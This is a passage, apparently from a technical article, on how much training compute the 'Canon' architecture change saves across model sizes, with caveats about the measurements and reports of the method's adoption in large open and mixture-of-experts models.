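| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 25% | 1.33× |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 37% | 1.59× |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 32% | 1.47× |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 28% | 1.39× |

An optimized version lengthens each training step by 2 to 3 percent, which hardly affects these figures. The figures may be slightly low, because the Canon models reached the target before they had finished lowering their learning rates. But MMLU scores fluctuated by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so the exact points at which models reached the target are uncertain. The Canon models also applied RoPE to only a quarter of each attention head, so the gain comes from the two changes together.

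Longer training may not be the only reason the gain became visible, because Allen-Zhu also switched to better training text and says the experiments cannot separate the two effects. The models in the smaller study were already carefully tuned, so in this case better tuning would not have been enough to reveal the gain.

According to Allen-Zhu, the developers of two very large open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since adopted this way of mixing neighbouring tokens, though at somewhat different places in each layer. Attention Residuals and a constrained form of hyper-connections also worked in larger models at Yandex and DeepSeek, despite the poor Tencent results. A method can therefore fail a test on a small dense model and still be useful in a large mixture-of-experts model with a recipe designed around it.
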